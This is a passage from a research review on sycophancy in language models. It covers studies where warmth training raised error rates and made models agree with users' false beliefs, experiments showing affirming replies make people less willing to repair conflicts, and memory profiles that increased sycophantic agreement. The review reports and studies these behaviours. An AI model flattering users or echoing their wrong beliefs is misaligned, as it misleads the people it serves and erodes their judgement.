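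The experiments described here varied warmth, praise and knowledge of the user. These often accompany matching but differ from it, and none of the experiments trained a model to match its users.

A model can also echo a user without agreeing. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish agreement sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation or flattery, from perspective sycophancy, which is excessive use of the user's viewpoint. If a user asks about a quarrel with a flatmate over the washing-up, the reply "You did nothing wrong" is agreement sycophancy. A reply that describes the flatmate only as the user sees her, and discusses how to make her change, shows perspective sycophancy even if it doesn't say who was right.

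### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether changing a model's style affects what it affirms. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations more warmly while keeping their exact meaning and facts. Warmth meant expressions of empathy, informal language, words such as "we", and phrases that validate the user. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to imitate the warmer replies.

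The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used an automatic warmth score to check that the training worked. The score compares how likely a text is to follow "The friend said" and "The stranger said". People also rated the trained models' replies as warmer.

The researchers asked each model questions with known answers before and after the training. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised error rates by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), most models will confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might call it "an interesting response".

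The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. One message began "I'm feeling down about everything lately" and then said that the Earth is flat. The original model corrected the user, while the warm one expressed sympathy and agreed.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
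| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but these averages are all near or below the bottom of that range.

Warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, which reflects a general loss of accuracy. Additional sycophancy can therefore account for only about 4 points of the 11-point increase when the user stated a wrong belief.

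### Was it the warmth?

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

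The most informative check was to train three models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below, so changing the style does not always reduce accuracy.

Telling three of the models to be warm, without any training, also tended to increase errors, though less consistently. For users with wrong beliefs, the increase reached 14 points in one model and 12 in another. This makes it more plausible that ChatGPT's instruction to match users' tone contributed to its sycophancy, but telling a model to be warm is different from telling it to sound like the user.

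The warm replies also differed from the originals in content as well as style. Validating phrases such as "you're right" express warmth, but they also state a position, and a model that learns to use them often may use them when the user is wrong. We therefore can't tell whether informal wording without validation would have reduced accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link between warmth and lower accuracy may come from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to be kind, or from earlier training in which human raters preferred warm answers to correct ones.

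An agent that matches tone would be warm only with users who write warmly. If these results carry over, its accuracy might fall for those users but not for users who write tersely. An average over all users could hide this difference.

### Friendly style and affirming content

To test whether style changes what users believe, researchers have to keep a reply's position fixed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in one of the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The three experiments had 2,405 American participants in total.

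In that experiment, 804 people each imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the poster's behaviour, in either a neutral or a friendly style. GPT-4o had produced the friendly replies by rewriting the neutral ones in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend, keeping the content the same.

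The second experiment, with 801 people, used only the neutral replies and varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written them. In the third, 800 people talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after an affirming reply than after a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

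| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, style varied | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, source varied | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

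People nevertheless rated the quality of the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the affirming model 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Using these ratings as a reward signal would therefore reward affirmation.

The comparison has no neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took a neutral reply as approval, which makes a true midpoint hard to create.

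Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship. The effect of affirmation on feeling right had a margin of error of about 0.3 points. The margin for style was probably similar, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of style, but not one nearly as large as the effect of affirmation. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to protect users from sycophancy.

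Style did affect how people saw the model. An affirming reply raised moral trust, the belief that the model has integrity, by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7 in the neutral style but by only about 0.04 in the friendly style, although this difference was barely significant. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also reported that friendliness raised moral trust by 0.41 points, apparently for critical replies. That result was no longer significant after the published paper corrected for the number of tests, but it suggests that a friendly tone could make honest criticism easier to accept.

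These findings are compatible with those of Ibrahim and colleagues, because the researchers in the style experiment fixed what each reply affirmed, while the warm models were free to answer differently. A warmer style may therefore do most of its harm by changing the model's answer, which then changes what the user believes.

### When agreement seems authentic

Sun and Wang (2025) found a similar pattern in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. The chatbot gave a balanced overview and asked for the user's opinion, then either argued for that opinion or kept presenting both sides. In each case its tone was either complimentary, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or neutral and professional.

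Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7:

| Manner | Took the user's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Taking the user's side made the chatbot seem less authentic when it complimented the user and more authentic when it didn't. This reversal was significant (p = 0.033), but the standard errors imply that neither difference would be significant on its own. Participants barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral one 4.81.

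Sun and Wang conclude that neutral agreement increases trust and complimentary agreement reduces it. They base this on a statistical model in which authenticity affects trust. They did not vary authenticity directly, so something else about the users or conversations could explain the link between authenticity and trust.

If the pattern is real, matching a user's tone could make agreement harder to notice. An agent that copied a plain-spoken user would give few compliments, so its agreement would resemble the version that seemed most authentic, without the flattery that might have alerted the user.

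Participants' attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly on average (p = 0.40). However, if agreement made supporters more favourable and sceptics less so, the two changes could cancel out. A test of echoing should measure whether people's starting opinions become more extreme.

Sycophancy can also reduce trust when users can check the answer. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people, some of whom used a model that gave false answers to agree with them. Those users relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards. People probably notice a false statement of fact more easily than a one-sided account of their own quarrel.

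### The same arguments in a warmer voice

Style might matter more when users have no opinion to defend. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested this with GPT-5.4 and 407 people. Participants read about the fictional city of Harborview, where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts.

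The assistant used the same prewritten arguments with everyone. In the warm version, it praised the participant's question and added emojis. In the personalised version, it explained the arguments through the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Some participants got both changes, and some got neither. The assistant did not know what each participant had decided, so it could not simply agree with them.

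The plain version persuaded people most, as measured by changes in their confidence. Warmth and personalisation each made the assistant less persuasive. Combining them restored some of the lost effect but was no more persuasive than the plain version. Participants' decisions did not differ detectably between versions. In all four, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The arguments had such a strong effect that style could add little.

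Earlier evidence on warmth is mixed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites one study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, and another in which people trusted an extroverted financial adviser more even though it gave worse advice. Yazan and colleagues' warm style was also rather crude. Users may react differently to an assistant that gradually adopts their way of writing than to one that opens with "Great question" and a row of emojis.

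### What the model knows about the user

Matching depends on information about the user, and that information can also reveal what the user wants to hear. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of such information with 38 American students who used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. They sent an average of 90 messages each, on subjects such as coursework, health and travel.

The researchers then gave five models ten questions based on Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each question ended with something like "Was I wrong?" They counted a reply as agreement sycophancy if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of a sample.

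Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a memory profile, a short summary of the student extracted from that history. The last two columns show the estimated percentage-point change from the rate without context.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | With conversation history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
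| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The estimate for Gemini implies that the share of sycophantic replies rose from 30% to roughly 75% with a memory profile.

When the researchers supplied the profile, they also told the model to personalise its answer, which they did not do with the conversation history. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have contributed more to the increase than the information about the user. A model told to personalise might treat reassurance as part of the request.

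Some of the effect of context was unrelated to the user. When the researchers replaced the students' conversations with unrelated synthetic ones of the same length, agreement sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. A long conversation may therefore make some models more agreeable regardless of its content. How accurately a model could describe a student's personality made no significant difference.

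Perspective sycophancy followed a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation history. The students rated how similar each explanation was to their own political views, from 1 to 4. Adding the history made no significant difference overall, but explanations were closer to a student's views when the model could accurately infer those views from the history. A very accurate model scored about a quarter to half a point higher than one that inferred nothing.

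This finding is an association, because the researchers did not control how much each student revealed. Students with strong or common political views may have been easier for the models to understand. Still, it suggests that checking only whether a model agrees with a user can miss a change in the viewpoint of its answers. For example, a model might explain a tax cut to a student who supports lower taxes and a new tax credit to another student, although neither asked it to agree with anything.

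Jain and colleagues did not test whether the models adopted the students' style or tone, so their experiment shows how knowing more about a user can affect a model, but not whether writing like the user would add to that effect.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all five of these models. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that the increase with personal context is not inevitable. Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Company You Keep*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models on 192 messages. In each message, someone described manipulative, self-important or callous behaviour and asked for approval. About 90% of the replies were corrective and 4% reinforced the behaviour. Claude never reinforced it, while Qwen3-Next did in 23% of the mildest cases.

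However, the corrective category is broad. One user described telling their parents about a brother's and sister's money problems, and asked whether it was natural for the parents to trust them more. GPT-5's answer began "Short answer: yes" and then advised how to do this fairly, yet it counted as corrective. The messages also came without personal context, so the results don't show whether a memory profile would make the models less critical.

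Henestrosa and colleagues measured the tone of the corrective replies separately. An automatic classifier scored Llama 3.3's replies 8.4 times as high for caring as Claude's. Llama also reinforced bad behaviour more often than Claude, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this is little evidence that a caring tone was the cause. The tone scores do show that a model can disagree with a user in very different tones.

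### Matching style without echoing views

Matching can make an answer easier to understand without changing what it recommends, so developers should not respond to the evidence against warmth by making every agent cold or formal. If someone with limited English asks how much of a painkiller is safe, an agent can use short sentences and the user's own word for the medicine, but the dose should be the same as in a technical answer. An agent can also accept questions written in dialect or with informal spelling.

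These uses of matching, like the shared names in the earlier naming games, have better support than matching meant to make the user like the agent.

Some users also value affirmation itself. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed discussions from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support, and argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be misguided. But other users described becoming dependent on the chatbot's approval, and one said it readily supplied illness data that made their health anxiety worse.

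A supportive reply can acknowledge that a quarrel with a flatmate was upsetting and still mention the flatmate's reasons for being angry. Jain and colleagues accept that adopting the user's perspective to some degree may help when giving personal advice, but consider it inappropriate in political discussions. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they did not test either method.

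### Crossing style with opinion

A direct test would vary the user's style and opinion separately. Researchers could start with questions that have known answers and write four versions of each. In a constructed example, one user writes "pretty sure antibiotics fix a cold, right?" and another writes "I believe that antibiotics are an effective treatment for the common cold." Two more users express the opposite opinion in the same two styles. The researchers then record how often the model says that antibiotics cure colds:

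| User's style | User thinks they do | User thinks they don't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 14% | 4% | 10 points |
| Formal | 7% | 4% | 3 points |

The difference in each row measures how much the model echoes the user's opinion. In these invented figures, it is 7 points larger for casual users. If the two differences were equal, the user's style would not be affecting the echoing, even if the model's tone differed greatly between the rows.

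A casual message might also affect the answer by suggesting something about the user's age or education. To check this, the researchers could instruct the model to answer the same messages formally. If the extra echoing disappears, the model's casual style probably caused it; otherwise, the model is probably responding to something else in the message.

To test a matching reward, researchers would train one copy of a model with the reward and another for a fixed style, using the same amount of training, and run the whole experiment on both. This comparison matters because training can change accuracy in either direction, as Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models show. They would also need to confirm that the rewarded model matches its users more.

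Questions without a known answer need a different measure. For the quarrel over the washing-up, researchers could give the model the user's and the flatmate's accounts of the same events, written in the same style. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong is agreeing too readily, whoever was right. To detect perspective sycophancy, researchers could count how many of the absent person's reasons each reply mentions. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective.

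Measuring how style matching affects users' opinions requires a separate experiment. Researchers would write each reply in a style that matches the user's and in one that doesn't, and ask independent readers to confirm that both versions make the same claims. They would also vary whether the reply agrees with the user, assign the versions at random, and measure each person's opinion before and after. Some participants should explain their opinions without talking to a model, because explaining an opinion can change it. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism with GPT-4o, includes such a group, who only recorded their own views.

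This experiment would need about 3,200 people to detect whether matching changes the effect of agreement by a fifth of a standard deviation. That is four times as many as it would take to detect a difference of that size between two groups, because the experiment compares two differences, each with its own error.
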